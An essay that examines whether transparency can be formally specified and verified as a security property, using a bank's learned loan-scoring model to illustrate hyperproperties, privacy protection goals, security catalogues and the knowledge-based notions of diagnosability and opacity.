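# Whether transparency can be specified and verified as a security property of complex systems

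## What a security property is and what transparency means

A security property is a condition that a system must meet even when someone is trying to break it. For example, a messaging service may have to keep conversations secret from eavesdroppers, and a payment system may have to prevent anyone from altering a balance without authority. Transparency ordinarily means that outsiders can see what an organisation or a machine does. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) observes that regulators, researchers and users increasingly demand transparency of artificial intelligence, while the companies that develop it say comparatively little on the subject. These demands differ a great deal, and few are stated in a way that would let an engineer prove or refute that a system meets them. Security engineers had much the same problem with secrecy decades ago and partly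 solved it.

A security claim has to name a system, an adversary with stated powers, and a condition that holds despite that adversary. "Customer records are safe" names no adversary, so nobody can refute it. A refutable version would be "An attacker who can send any number of loan applications and read the replies, but cannot get into the bank's servers, learns nothing about another customer's income." A single successful attack by such an attacker would disprove this claim. It gives no assurance against an attacker who bribes an administrator, because it does not cover that power.

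The condition must also be separate from the description of the system. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides on work that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer presented in 1982, separates the "policy", which defines the security requirements, from the "model", which describes what the system does. The slides set out the work in stages: determine what a community needs, express the need as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that it satisfies the policy. Most public argument about transparency is still about needs and does not state a formal requirement.

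### A bank, its model and the people around it

Suppose a bank that lends to private customers scores applicants with a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes largely from training on past loans rather than from hand-written rules. The bank lends or declines based on the score, though a loan officer can override it. An outside auditor checks the bank for unlawful discrimination, and an attacker probes the system for data or money.

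| Party | Wants to know | Wants to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Whether an applicant will repay | The model, customers' records and, at times, its own mistakes |
| Applicant | Why the bank declined, and whether it treated others by the same rule | Income and debts, from everyone except the bank |
| Auditor | Which model scored each application, who overrode it, and whether ethnicity or sex affected the result | Which files the next inspection will cover |
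| Attacker | Other customers' records, or the answers that get a bad loan approved | The probing itself |

An auditor and an attacker are both outsiders who want to look inside the system. No purely technical feature of the system makes the auditor's interest legitimate and the attacker's illegitimate, so someone has to write that distinction into the requirement.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

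Textbooks and standards usually divide security into three properties. *Defining Information Security* (Lundgren and Möller, 2017) quotes the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definitions. Confidentiality means that "information is not made available or disclosed to unauthorized individuals, entities, or processes". Integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness", and availability is the "property of being accessible and usable upon demand by an authorized entity". The bank loses confidentiality when the attacker reads an income record. It loses integrity when somebody falsifies the repayment histories used to train the model, and it loses availability when a flood of fake requests keeps loan officers from getting scores.

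Lundgren and Möller argue that confidentiality, integrity and availability do not define security. A time-lock protects the contents of a safe by making them unavailable, so security does not always require availability. The three properties can also all hold in a system that is not secure. If someone takes the children of a system's chief administrator hostage, every file remains confidential, accurate and accessible until the hostage-taker gives an order, yet an enemy already controls the whole system. Lundgren and Möller propose instead that an object is secure for a given stakeholder if and only if every agent has exactly the appropriate access to every part of it.

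Whether or not one adopts the replacement, the objection shows that the ISO definitions of confidentiality and availability both depend on a list of who is authorised, which comes from outside the system. With transparency, the dispute is over who belongs on that list. If the bank alone decides who may read its decision records and leaves the auditor out, an auditor who reads them has breached confidentiality in the ISO sense.

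### What a single run can show

To prove anything about a system, engineers need a mathematical representation of its behaviour. They usually use a trace, the sequence of events in one run. For example, an application arrives, the model computes a score, and the bank sends a letter. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) represents a run as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma = s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. Using states instead of events makes little difference, since a state can include the event that led to it. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

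Alpern and Schneider distinguish two kinds of property. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, for example that the bank never sends a decision before the model has produced a score. A run that breaks this rule does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo the violation. Formally, whenever $\sigma \notin P$, some finite prefix of $\sigma$ has no continuation in $P$. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, for example that every applicant gets an answer. No finite part of a run can violate this requirement, because the answer may still come. Formally, every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation in $P$.

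Safety and liveness properties also need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one needs a quantity that keeps falling as the system works towards its goal and that cannot fall forever, such as the number of applications ahead in a queue. Alpern and Schneider prove that every trace property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let $\bar{P}$ be the smallest safety property that contains $P$, and let $L$ contain every trace except those that are in $\bar{P}$ but not in $P$. Then $L$ is a liveness property, and $\bar{P} \cap L = P$. For example, "The bank eventually answers, and until then shows the file to nobody outside" splits into a liveness property, that the bank eventually answers, and a safety property, that it shows the file to nobody outside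 before it answers.

A deadline turns a liveness promise into a safety promise, so someone with only finite records can detect a breach. An applicant who has waited three years still cannot prove that a bank broke a promise to answer eventually. If the bank had promised to answer within thirty days, a record showing no answer by day thirty-one would prove the breach.

### What only a comparison of runs can show

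Secrecy does not fit this scheme, because the trace of a single run, however detailed, cannot show whether secrecy holds. Suppose the attacker applies for a loan and the bank declines. Another customer's repayment history was among the training data, and the reply may have revealed something about it. Checking this requires comparing the run with another in which that customer's history is different, to see whether the reply changes.

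*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general theory, in which a system is a set $T$ of traces. A trace property $P$ is also a set of traces, and it holds of the system when $T \subseteq P$, which one can check trace by trace. A hyperproperty $\mathbf{H}$ is a set of the systems that are acceptable as wholes, and it holds when $T \in \mathbf{H}$. Some hyperproperties don't concern secrets. For example, "The mean response time over all runs is below one second" is a hyperproperty because whether a slow run is tolerable depends on how fast the others are.

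Their leading example is noninterference, the property that changing protected inputs never changes what a given party sees. In the version that they take from Goguen and Meseguer, for deterministic machines, it reads

$$\forall t \in T\ \ \exists t' \in T:\quad \mathrm{ev}_{H\mathrm{in}}(t') = \varepsilon \ \wedge\ \mathrm{ev}_L(t') = \mathrm{ev}_L(t).$$

Here $\mathrm{ev}_{H\mathrm{in}}$ picks out the secret ("high") inputs in a trace, $\varepsilon$ is the empty sequence, and $\mathrm{ev}_L$ picks out the events visible to a party without clearance. So for every run, the system must also contain a run that has no secret inputs and looks identical to that party.

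Refuting a condition of this kind takes at least two runs, and sometimes two are enough. Observational determinism, a closely related condition, requires that runs that start out looking the same to the low observer continue to look the same. If the attacker sends the same application twice, nothing has changed except another customer's record, and the bank accepts once and declines once, that pair of runs disproves the condition. Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty "$k$-safety" when $k$ traces always suffice to expose a violation. They show that verifying one reduces to verifying an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies of the system running side by side. Existing proof methods therefore work for many hyperproperties, but not all. Some versions of noninterference for nondeterministic systems require certain further runs to exist, and no finite collection of observations can prove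 that a required run will never occur.

Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer outside a black box who watches each run as it happens and can restart the system at will. An auditor who is allowed to submit test applications is in roughly that position. An applicant who applied once has only a single trace and cannot establish from it whether a different ethnicity would have changed the outcome.

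Strict noninterference is an unrealistic requirement for a learned model with respect to its training data, because training is meant to let past customers' records shape later scores. A realistic requirement limits the leak. The framework can express such a limit, since "less than $k$ bits over every series of experiments" is also a hyperproperty, but it does not determine the value of $k$.

Engineers commonly start from a loose specification and narrow it step by step, removing possible behaviours until a program remains. Narrowing never invalidates a trace property, but it can invalidate a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, with the choice left open. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it meets a policy of independence from the secret, but one legitimate narrowing always outputs the secret and violates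 that policy. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the same observation about step-by-step development, and adds that simply outlawing certain behaviours cannot capture security properties. A regulator who approves the specification of a lending system has therefore not approved every program that conforms to it.

The classic triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability does not match this classification. Clarkson and Schneider found no information-flow policy that was a trace property, while their examples of integrity include safety, hypersafety (the same idea for sets of runs) and hyperliveness. Availability may concern the longest wait in any run, which is safety, or the average wait over all runs, which is not. They knew of no formalisation that characterises all three together in general, so placing a property in the triad does not make it precise.

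### Senses of transparency

The oldest technical sense of transparency is openness of design. Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set out six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders could use among themselves for an unlimited time. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and can fall into the enemy's hands without harm. By "secret" he means the tables, dictionaries and mechanical devices, not the key. If a system depends on secrecy and too many people hold it, he reasoned, every engagement in which one of them takes part may compromise it. Claude Shannon later put the idea as "The enemy knows the system being used", a maxim that Hall and colleagues quote. According to the encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, it is still one of the main design principles of modern cryptosystems. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's principle of open design,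 from 1975, extends it from ciphers to protection mechanisms in general.

Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a good design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on that secrecy. The bank's harder problem is separating the design from the key. This is easy with a cipher, where one can publish the algorithm and keep the key secret. But the numerical weights of a learned model contain the scoring rule, which an applicant may have reason to see, and may also contain traces of the customers whose records it was trained on.

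A second, more political sense of transparency concerns organisations. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of log-based transparency technologies, cites a dictionary definition on which an organisation is transparent when its "theories and practices are publicly visible", which reduces the chance of corruption. Freedom of information laws support this kind of transparency, as does the right under European data protection law to a copy of one's own data. But Hicks also reports a finding by Laurence Ferry and Peter Eckersley that when English local authorities had to publish datasets with little context instead of undergoing formal audits, fewer people could make sense of the data and accountability weakened.

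Applicants usually take transparency to mean an explanation of the decision, which neither an open design nor a published dataset guarantees. Hicks notes that a person may know the inputs, rules and outcomes of a complex system and still not understand its processes. He also cites Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the way algorithms operate at scale. (Burrell uses "opacity" in the everyday sense, not for the formal property of the same name, which means that an observer can never be sure a secret event has occurred.) Publication removes deliberate secrecy but may not reduce the other two kinds of opacity.

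Finally, programmers use "transparent" in nearly the opposite way. Disk encryption is transparent when people open and save files as before, without noticing it. A supplier who advertises a scoring model as transparent to loan officers may mean that the officers cannot tell it is there.

From here on, transparency means the guarantee that a named observer learns, within a stated time, whether a named kind of fact about a system holds. For the bank, this could mean that for every declined application, the auditor learns within thirty days whether the registered version of the model produced the score, even if bank staff try to prevent it. An open design, a published report or an explanation may help provide this guarantee, but none of them is the guarantee itself. The auditor must learn the answer either way, because an auditor who is told only when the registered version was used can conclude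 little from hearing nothing.

The adversary in that example is the bank. Confidentiality normally treats the operator as the defender and outsiders as the threat. Access controls do the same, and Hicks says they tend to favour those who design or commission them. An operator that holds the error logs can influence what becomes public. Hicks gives the example of Horizon, the accounting system linked to one of the biggest miscarriages of justice in the United Kingdom.

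### What makes the system complex

Here, a complex system has many components and several operators, and no party has a complete model of it. A system is not complex just because it is large. The bank might buy its model from one company, rent servers from another, draw credit histories from a third, and let its own officers overrule the result. A proof about the scoring program would not cover the officers' decisions.

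*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) presents a formal model of such a system, with symbolic components, neural components, services that interact with the world, and external producers of information. The model has to allow for repeated calls to the same component returning different results, and for the world changing before any service observes the change. In the paper's running example, an AI agent checks a passport application and the user then edits a required field. The successful check stays on record, although its evidence concerns the earlier draft. The semantics can express when relying on the old check is unjustified, but it takes the domain knowledge, the sources of authority and the policy as given and does not verify them.

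Hall and colleagues argue that because nobody can fully describe systems this complex, engineers have to work with abstractions, and must say what an abstraction fails to guarantee as plainly as what it guarantees. Hicks argues that complete formal verification of complex systems is currently unrealistic, and that it would not prevent harm from a system that works exactly as intended but applies a harmful norm. There is no full description of the system from which an auditor could deduce which model scored an applicant. The auditor therefore depends on records that the bank and its suppliers keep, and any of them may have a reason to alter theirs.

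## Whether transparency belongs beside confidentiality and integrity

If an auditor has to rely on the bank's records, someone has to require those records while engineers are still designing the system. Engineers already routinely design for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In 2009, privacy specialists in Germany began to propose adding transparency and other goals to those three.

### The privacy protection goals

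The specialists called these aims protection goals. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (Danezis, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2014) uses the term for abstract, context-independent qualities of an IT system that help engineers find risks and choose safeguards. An earlier extension of the classic three was the privacy class that the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying computer security, has had since 1999. It covers anonymity, pseudonymity, unlinkability and unobservability. *Privacy Protection Goals and Their Implications for eID Systems* (Zwingelberg and Hansen, 2012) reports that the class never reached the standing of the classic three in practice. Its four entries all limit what systems can learn about people, and none requires a system to be transparent to the people it affects.

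The new goals were unlinkability, transparency and intervenability. Unlinkability means that nobody can connect personal data across areas that serve different purposes. Intervenability means that people, especially those whose data a system processes, can correct, stop or overrule the processing. Accounts of their origin differ slightly. Danezis and colleagues date all three goals to 2009, while von Maltitz, Diekmann and Carle, in *Privacy Assessment of Software Architectures based on Static Taint Analysis* (2016), credit Martin Rost and Andreas Pfitzmann with unlinkability and transparency and say that Bock and Rost added intervenability later. By October 2010, Rost was presenting the three together as "the new protection goals" in *Die Neuen Schutzziele* (2010).

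Some German data protection laws took up the terms, as did a 2014 report by Danezis and colleagues, published by ENISA, the European Union's agency for network and information security. Germany's Standard Data Protection Model, which the country's data protection authorities use, adopted the goals and added data minimisation. ENISA's *Data Protection Engineering* (2022) still has a chapter on transparency, intervenability and tools for user control. This uptake is weaker evidence than it looks, because Marit Hansen, who co-wrote the 2014 report, came from the same regional data protection authority as Rost.

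Danezis and colleagues define transparency as the assurance that people can understand and reconstruct all privacy-relevant processing at any time, including its legal, technical and organisational setting. "At any time" means before, during and after processing. Before processing, the bank tells an applicant that a model will score her and where it will get her credit history. European law makes this a condition of valid consent. The bank needs the same kind of information from its supplier before it buys the model. While the application is under way, a status page can show the applicant which checks the bank is running. Afterwards, logs let her or an auditor reconstruct what the bank did, and an auditor can compare them with what the bank said it would do.

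How much to disclose depends on the audience, and a log that satisfies an authority may be useless to an individual. Individuals need information to exercise their rights, companies need it to evaluate the contractors that process data for them, and authorities need it to supervise both companies and contractors.

### Opposed goals

*Protection Goals for Privacy Engineering* (Hansen, Jensen and Rost, 2015) arranges six protection goals as a star with three axes, each running between two opposites. At their extremes, confidentiality gives no access to anyone unauthorised, while availability gives everybody full access. Integrity allows no changes to data and processes, while intervenability allows all of them. Unlinkability allows no linkable data and no disclosure of the process, while transparency requires full linkability and full disclosure. For example, a bank that has to show an auditor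 whether it declines applicants of one ethnicity more often than others must link its decisions to data on ethnicity, which unlinkability would keep separate.

Zwingelberg and Hansen expect designers to settle such conflicts case by case, considering the sensitivity of the data, the attackers they expect, the older components they must keep and the law. Often the solution is to distinguish between parties, for example by letting only the auditor link two sets of records. Sometimes one of the goals is unnecessary. Regional statistics on energy consumption may not need confidentiality if nobody can trace them to a household, though they still need integrity and availability. But some countries forbid sending detailed energy statistics abroad, because a foreign power could detect preparations for war in them, so in those countries the statistics do need confidentiality.

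Zwingelberg and Hansen argue for this scheme on practical grounds. Security engineers are used to working with protection goals, and lawyers to weighing conflicting interests, so a shared list helps them talk to each other. That is a good reason to put transparency on a checklist, but it does not show that anyone can verify transparency.

### A word without fixed content

Hicks objects that calling for transparency does not settle who discloses what information to whom, in what form or by what means. For example, a bank could publish its annual lending totals and call itself transparent.

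Confidentiality leaves similar gaps, since it too depends on a list of who is authorised. Integrity may be even less clearly defined. Ladkin's *The CIA Triad* (2017), written when German standards bodies were considering whether to add confidentiality, integrity and availability to an international vocabulary, finds many notions of integrity in use. Some describe a technical system, another describes a system together with its users, and a functional safety standard treats integrity as a number. If missing details were enough to disqualify a concept, they would disqualify all three of these properties too.

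Transparency still differs from confidentiality because its strictest reading is not a usable default. An engineer can safely deny access to anyone a confidentiality policy does not mention, but cannot meet a bare demand for transparency by disclosing everything. Danezis and colleagues say that full transparency may be neither possible nor desirable, because of law enforcement and business secrets. The engineer therefore has to get answers to Hicks's questions first.

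Von Maltitz and colleagues show how far one set of answers can go. They label each kind of personal data and follow the labels through a system's design, a method known as taint analysis. In their illustration, a house reports its energy use, the owner's phone reports her location, and a control box receives both. Before anything goes to the energy supplier, another component removes the location:

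$$\{\text{energy}, \text{location}\} \setminus \{\text{location}\} = \{\text{energy}\}.$$

They proved their tool sound with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In a case study of a system that collects measurements from Android phones, they audited the running implementation down to its firewall rules and found previously unknown bugs. But their theorems concern where data may flow. They treat transparency as a requirement on the model, which should give administrators an overview of the processing and let individual users see what happens to their own data. The owner of the house learns where her location goes only if somebody shows her the model and the real system matches it.

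### Whether disclosure changes conduct

People usually want transparency for the sake of accountability, so that someone who does wrong has to answer for it. Danezis and colleagues themselves call transparency a prerequisite for accountability. If disclosure rarely leads to accountability, even a precise demand for information may be misdirected, and engineers might do better to aim at accountability directly.

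The evidence Hicks collects gives little support to the idea that disclosure works by itself. Amitai Etzioni found little evidence that transparency is effective at holding anyone to account. He argues that it can supplement regulation but not replace it, because citizens lack the time and resources to demand and analyse data themselves. Harlan Yu and David Robinson argue that a government can publish data without becoming more accountable, since publication need not change how it works. Greater access to government information has not increased public trust either. Labelling a dataset as flawed does not stop anyone from training a faulty model on it, and a company that can influence the labelling may use the label as cover.

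In the English local authorities that Ferry and Eckersley studied, the published datasets appeared at the same time as formal audits stopped. Their finding therefore shows that publication was a poor substitute for audit, but not that it would have been useless alongside one. They also found that in countries without effective accountability rules, transparency can help people get around a corrupt official audit.

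Disclosure can also change conduct for the worse. Hicks notes that people who know they are being watched may hide what they do and perform worse. He expects observation not to affect software, because its performance depends on its code and infrastructure. That is plausible for the bank's scoring program, but its loan officers might stop writing down their real reasons for overruling a score. Hicks also conjectures that if secure logging is cheap to install and expensive to cheat, honest operators will have lower costs than dishonest ones, except when a system is so bad that honest records would discredit it.

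Transparency differs less from confidentiality, integrity and availability than the objection implies. The bank's customers want their income records kept confidential because of what others might do with them, and they want the service available because they need loans. A property can be worth verifying even if it is only a means. Most of the evidence also concerns publication, which is weaker than a guarantee that a named observer learns a named fact. Residents who received spreadsheets without context had no guarantee that they would learn whether their council had misspent money. But even a perfect guarantee would not fully answer the objection, because an auditor might learn within a day that the bank had used an unregistered model and have no power to act.

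### Understanding as part of the requirement

The privacy engineers' definition of transparency requires people to understand the data processing, and no proof about a computer system can establish that a loan applicant understands it. This seems like a reason to keep transparency separate from properties that engineers can verify.

Ladkin's analysis of confidentiality casts doubt on that reason. He considers a multilevel secure system, which sorts files and users into ranked classes. Users may read files of their own class or below and write to files of their own class or above. Suppose engineers have formally proved that the system enforces these rules, but an administrator then mistakenly gives every user the credentials for the highest class. Every user can then read every file, although the technical system has not changed. Ladkin concludes that confidentiality is "irreducibly sociotechnical",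 meaning that it depends on people and their arrangements as well as on machines.

The example supports that conclusion less than it suggests. The proof remains correct because it concerns users as the system classifies them, but an assumption about how the administrator would hand out credentials was wrong. So "confidentiality" covers both a condition on the machine, which engineers can prove, and an expectation about people, which they cannot. This reading fits Ladkin's advice to verify the purely technical parts and write down what people must do before and after them. The assumptions behind technical proofs also need checking. A proof about online banking may assume that transaction numbers cannot be guessed or reused, and someone must check separately that this is true of the bank's numbers.

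Transparency can be divided into two parts in the same way. The system must deliver evidence that establishes which model scored an application, and the auditor must open that evidence and draw the right conclusion. Engineers can try to prove the first part and write the second into the auditor's procedures.

The comparison with confidentiality is limited because transparency depends on an auditor acting, while confidentiality can hold even if staff do nothing. Proofs of secrecy also usually assume a very strong attacker, often one who controls the whole network, so they still hold if the real attacker is weaker. A proof of transparency that assumed an auditor who draws every valid inference would fail as soon as a real auditor missed something. A transparency requirement therefore has to limit the auditor's work, ideally to a check that an ordinary computer can run.

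Lundgren and Möller's criticism of confidentiality, integrity and availability also weakens the objection. Besides the hostage case, they imagine an employee who is allowed to read secret files and copies them for an outsider, but whose plot is discovered before he can hand them over. Confidentiality in the ISO sense is intact, yet Lundgren and Möller hold that security was breached. If they are right, security itself partly depends on human intentions, and nobody can exclude transparency merely because it involves people.

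Their own "appropriate access" definition makes some transparency part of security, because it treats too little access as a failure, just like too much. A lending system that locks out an auditor who ought to see its records would be insecure from the regulator's point of view, even if it kept attackers out. But transparency requires more than access, since the auditor may be able to read the records and still be unable to tell whether they are true.

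### What the catalogues list

Catalogues of security properties give some indication of what engineers try to verify. *From What to How* (Sayar, Messe and colleagues, 2025) puts five properties at the top of its taxonomy: confidentiality, integrity, availability, authorisation and "human confidence", which means that people do not let an attacker trick them into giving away information or acting on the attacker's behalf. Transparency is absent, and accountability appears among the known security properties in the introduction but not in the taxonomy. One entry under confidentiality is close to the opposite of transparency, since it requires that an attacker cannot infer the system's actual behaviour, configuration or security mechanisms.

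Sayar and colleagues' method probably explains much of this. They took their top-level properties from standards and derived the rest by asking what each attack in public catalogues of attack techniques violates. Such catalogues mainly describe people attacking someone else's system, so they are unlikely to yield a property that protects against the system's own operator. The team then modelled properties in Event-B, a formal language, to check that each lower property was a proper refinement of the one above. As a result, they moved authenticity from the top level to under integrity. This kind of check cannot reveal a missing property because it only tests those already listed.

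Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand (2026), in *Bridging Theory and Practice*, started instead from the terms researchers use in practice. They collected 53 papers from 2022 to 2025 that analysed security protocols with ProVerif or Tamarin, two programs that search for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. They reduced 64 terms to five groups: authentication (38 occurrences), confidentiality (35), privacy (31), integrity (23) and accountability (7). Transparency is again missing, but the groups cover several of its components. Accountability includes the ability to trace a message to its sender. Integrity includes non-equivocation, the requirement not to show different versions of the same record to different parties, though only one of the papers verified it.

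Tudorache and colleagues kept only properties that they could not break down into simpler ones, so they excluded other relevant properties, including the verifiability of votes and remote attestation, in which a machine gives signed evidence of the software it is running. They rate accountability as very hard to verify, because the model has to include the evidence and someone to judge it as well as the messages.

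Their formula for non-equivocation shows how much can go wrong between a word and a property:

$$\forall k, m_1, m_2:\quad \mathrm{valid}(k, m_1) \wedge \mathrm{valid}(k, m_2) \Rightarrow m_1 = m_2.$$

Here $\mathrm{valid}(k, m)$ means that message $m$ carries a valid signature under key $k$. Taken literally, the formula forbids signing two different messages with one key. A bank that honestly signed an updated decision log every day would violate it on the second day. A usable version has to specify which messages must agree, such as two copies of the log for the same date.

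The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2017) explained that its guidance had concentrated on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and that privacy risks extend beyond unauthorised access. Its Internal Report 8062 therefore introduced predictability, manageability and disassociability as privacy engineering objectives for federal systems. Mondaq's *NIST Publishes Introduction to Privacy Engineering and Risk Management* reproduces these objectives. Predictability, the word NIST chose rather than transparency, means that individuals, owners and operators can make reliable assumptions about personal information and how a system processes it.

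An earlier NIST discussion draft connected predictability with avoiding unpleasant surprises that cause a public backlash. People hope disclosure will prevent such surprises, but the amount disclosed does not determine whether it does. A bank might publish a thousand pages about its model and still surprise its customers, or explain in one paragraph how it uses their data and then do what it said. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik calls predictability an important aspect of achieving transparency, so the two ideas are close.

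However, predictability cannot replace transparency where the operator is the adversary. According to NIST's workshop slides (2014), the objectives are mainly meant for unanticipated consequences of normal system behaviour, while standard security principles address malicious actors. A customer who believes a bank's false account of its lending model has made an unreliable assumption, but the predictability objective itself gives her no way to discover this.

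| Catalogue | Basis | Main entries | Closest to transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danezis and colleagues | Earlier work on privacy engineering | The classic three, unlinkability, transparency, intervenability | Transparency |
| Sayar and colleagues | Standards and known attacks | The classic three, authorisation, human confidence | Non-repudiation, under integrity |
| Tudorache and colleagues | 53 papers using two verification programs | Authentication, confidentiality, privacy, integrity, accountability | Accountability, and non-equivocation under integrity |
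| NIST | Privacy engineering for US federal systems | Predictability, manageability, disassociability | Predictability |

### Goals and properties

The catalogues disagree partly because they list different kinds of thing, goals and properties. A goal guides design and can be met to different degrees. Designers can trade it against other goals, and its importance varies between systems. A property is either true or false of a given system under stated assumptions. Hansen and colleagues blur this distinction when they define each protection goal as "the property that" something holds. No system could have both full linkability and no linkable data, the two ends of their third axis, but unlinkability and transparency can both be goals of one design.

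Lundgren and Möller anticipate and reject this defence of the classic three. They argue that availability cannot properly serve as a goal either, since security does not always require it. They give the example of an artwork made of magnetic words that anyone may rearrange, where protecting the integrity of the text would defeat the purpose. This objection is sound against a fixed list of goals that every system must meet, but it has less force against Zwingelberg and Hansen's practice, which gives little or no weight to a goal where the case does not call for it.

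Confidentiality is also a goal in this sense, with several distinct properties under it. Tudorache and colleagues give separate formulas for plain secrecy and for forward secrecy, which requires that past session keys stay secret even if a long-term key leaks later. A protocol can have the first and lack the second, so whether it is "confidential" depends on which formula is chosen. The same is true of transparency, but researchers have worked out far fewer formulas for it.

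"The bank should be open about its lending" is a goal, while a guarantee that the auditor learns within thirty days whether the bank used the registered model is a candidate property. A bank could satisfy this guarantee without ever explaining a decision to an applicant, and a generally open bank could violate it by missing one deadline. An engineer can prove or refute the guarantee only if "learns" is defined in a way that does not depend on how attentive a particular auditor is.

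## Transparency defined as what an observer is guaranteed to learn

In logic, an observer knows a statement if it is true in every run of the system that fits what the observer has seen so far. This definition does not depend on how attentive the observer is. Suppose the bank's auditor has seen ten ordinary reports. If any run of the system combines ten such reports with an unregistered model, the auditor does not know that the bank used the registered one. Whether such a run exists depends on the system and on what the auditor sees, and an engineer can prove or disprove that one exists.

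Security researchers already use this definition for the classic properties. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (Soloviev, Balliu and Guanciale, 2023) uses it to express confidentiality, integrity and declassification (the deliberate release of secret information), and proves that these versions are equivalent to standard trace-based definitions. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) apply the same idea to detecting faults in running systems and supply most of what a definition of transparency needs.

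### What the observer sees and knows

Bollig describes each step of a run by the set of basic facts that hold at that step. Suppose the bank's logging program sends the auditor one line a day. Let $p$ mean that the line is ordinary, $r$ that it is a mismatch notice, and $e$ that the bank scored an application with an unregistered version of the model that day. A full trace might begin $\{p\}\{p,e\}\{p\}\{r\}$. The auditor can see $p$ and $r$ but not $e$, so the same four days look like $\{p\}\{p\}\{p\}\{r\}$. In general, an observer $a$ can see only the facts in a set $AP_a$, so it sees each step $\sigma$ as $\mathrm{obs}_a(\sigma) = \sigma \cap AP_a$.

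Two runs look the same to the observer up to step $k$ if they produce the same observations in the same order up to that step. The observer remembers everything and counts every step, including steps with nothing to see. Let $T$ be the set of traces that a system $S$ can produce, and let $t_{\le k}$ be the first $k$ steps of the trace $t$. Then "$a$ knows $\varphi$ at step $k$ of $t$" means

$$S,t,k \models \mathsf{K}_a\varphi \iff S,t',k \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } t' \in T \text{ with } \mathrm{obs}_a(t'_{\le k}) = \mathrm{obs}_a(t_{\le k}).$$

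Whatever the observer knows in this sense is true, because the actual run is one of the runs that fit the observations.

The definition assumes an observer who draws every valid conclusion, but a program can do this for the auditor. Bollig constructs a "knowledge monitor", which keeps a list of all the internal states the system might be in. After each observation, it replaces the list with the states the system could have reached from those by a step matching the observation. When every state on the list implies that the event has happened, the monitor reports it, so the auditor has to read only one output.

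### Diagnosability and opacity

The two central properties use three symbols for time. $\mathsf{G}$ means "at every step from now on", $\mathsf{F}$ means "now or at some later step", and $\mathsf{P}$ means "now or at some earlier step". Diagnosability is the property that whenever an event $\varphi$ occurs, the observer eventually knows that it did:

$$\mathsf{G}(\varphi \to \mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{K}_a\,\mathsf{P}\,\varphi).$$

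In words: at every step, if $\varphi$ holds, then now or later $a$ knows that $\varphi$ has happened. Opacity is the property that the observer can never be sure that a secret event has occurred:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathsf{K}_a\,\mathsf{P}\,\varphi.$$

This means that $a$ never knows that $\varphi$ has happened. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) describes diagnosability as "always eventually know" and long-run opacity as "always not know". They are dual in the sense that diagnosability requires the knowledge $\mathsf{K}_a\mathsf{P}\varphi$ after every occurrence of $\varphi$, while opacity forbids it at every step.

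Opacity and diagnosability are not logical opposites, because a system can lack both. Opacity fails if the observer learns in even one run that the event happened, while diagnosability requires the observer to learn this in every run in which the event happens. If the logging program sends a mismatch notice after some unregistered uses of the model but not after others, the system has neither property, because the observer learns of only some of those uses. A system can have both properties only if the event never happens.

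*A General Language-Based Framework for Specifying and Verifying Notions of Opacity* (Wintenberg, Blischke and colleagues, 2021) compares how secret and non-secret runs look from outside. "Total opacity" requires every secret run to look like some non-secret run, while "partial opacity" requires this of only at least one secret run. The paper connects partial opacity with diagnosability, since faults are detectable only where there is no such overlap. However, comparing complete runs slightly overstates what an auditor can learn. Suppose an honest bank eventually sends a certificate of good conduct and a dishonest one never does. Their complete, infinite records differ, but there is no day on which the auditor can conclude from a missing certificate that the bank has cheated.

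The auditor must also be guaranteed to find out, and a chance of finding out is not enough. Bollig calls a property monitorable if, whatever the observer has seen so far, some continuation would settle whether the property holds. A bank that could publish the answer on any day, but is not required to, meets this condition even if it never publishes.

The opacity formula prevents an attacker from learning that a customer has missed a payment, but it allows the attacker to learn that the customer has never missed one. For facts such as health or membership of a protected group, Bollig describes a two-sided version, under which the attacker can never know whether the event has happened.

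### Four versions of the lending system

Bollig compares four small systems in which an error happens at most once per run. Here, $*$ means any finite number of repetitions, $\omega$ means infinite repetition, and $+$ means "or". The runs of each system have the form $\{p\}^\omega + F$. The first part is an honest run, in which the auditor receives ordinary lines forever. The second part, $F$, contains the runs in which the bank uses an unregistered model, and only $F$ differs between the systems.

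| System | Runs with an error ($F$) | The bank's version | Does the auditor find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | $\{p\}^*\{p,e\}\{p\}\{r\}^\omega$ | Mismatch notices start two days after the use | Yes, after two steps |
| $S_2$ | $\{p\}^*\{p,e\}\{p\}^\omega$ | No mismatch notice exists | Never |
| $S_3$ | $\{p\}^*\{e\}\{p\}^\omega$ | The logging program cannot file a line for an unregistered version, so that day's line is missing | Yes, at once |
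| $S_4$ | $\{p\}^*\{p,e\}\{p\}^*\{r\}^\omega$ | Mismatch notices start when an internal review ends | Yes, but with no limit on the delay |

In $S_2$, whenever the bank uses an unregistered model, the auditor sees exactly what it would see in an honest run, so the system is opaque and not diagnosable.

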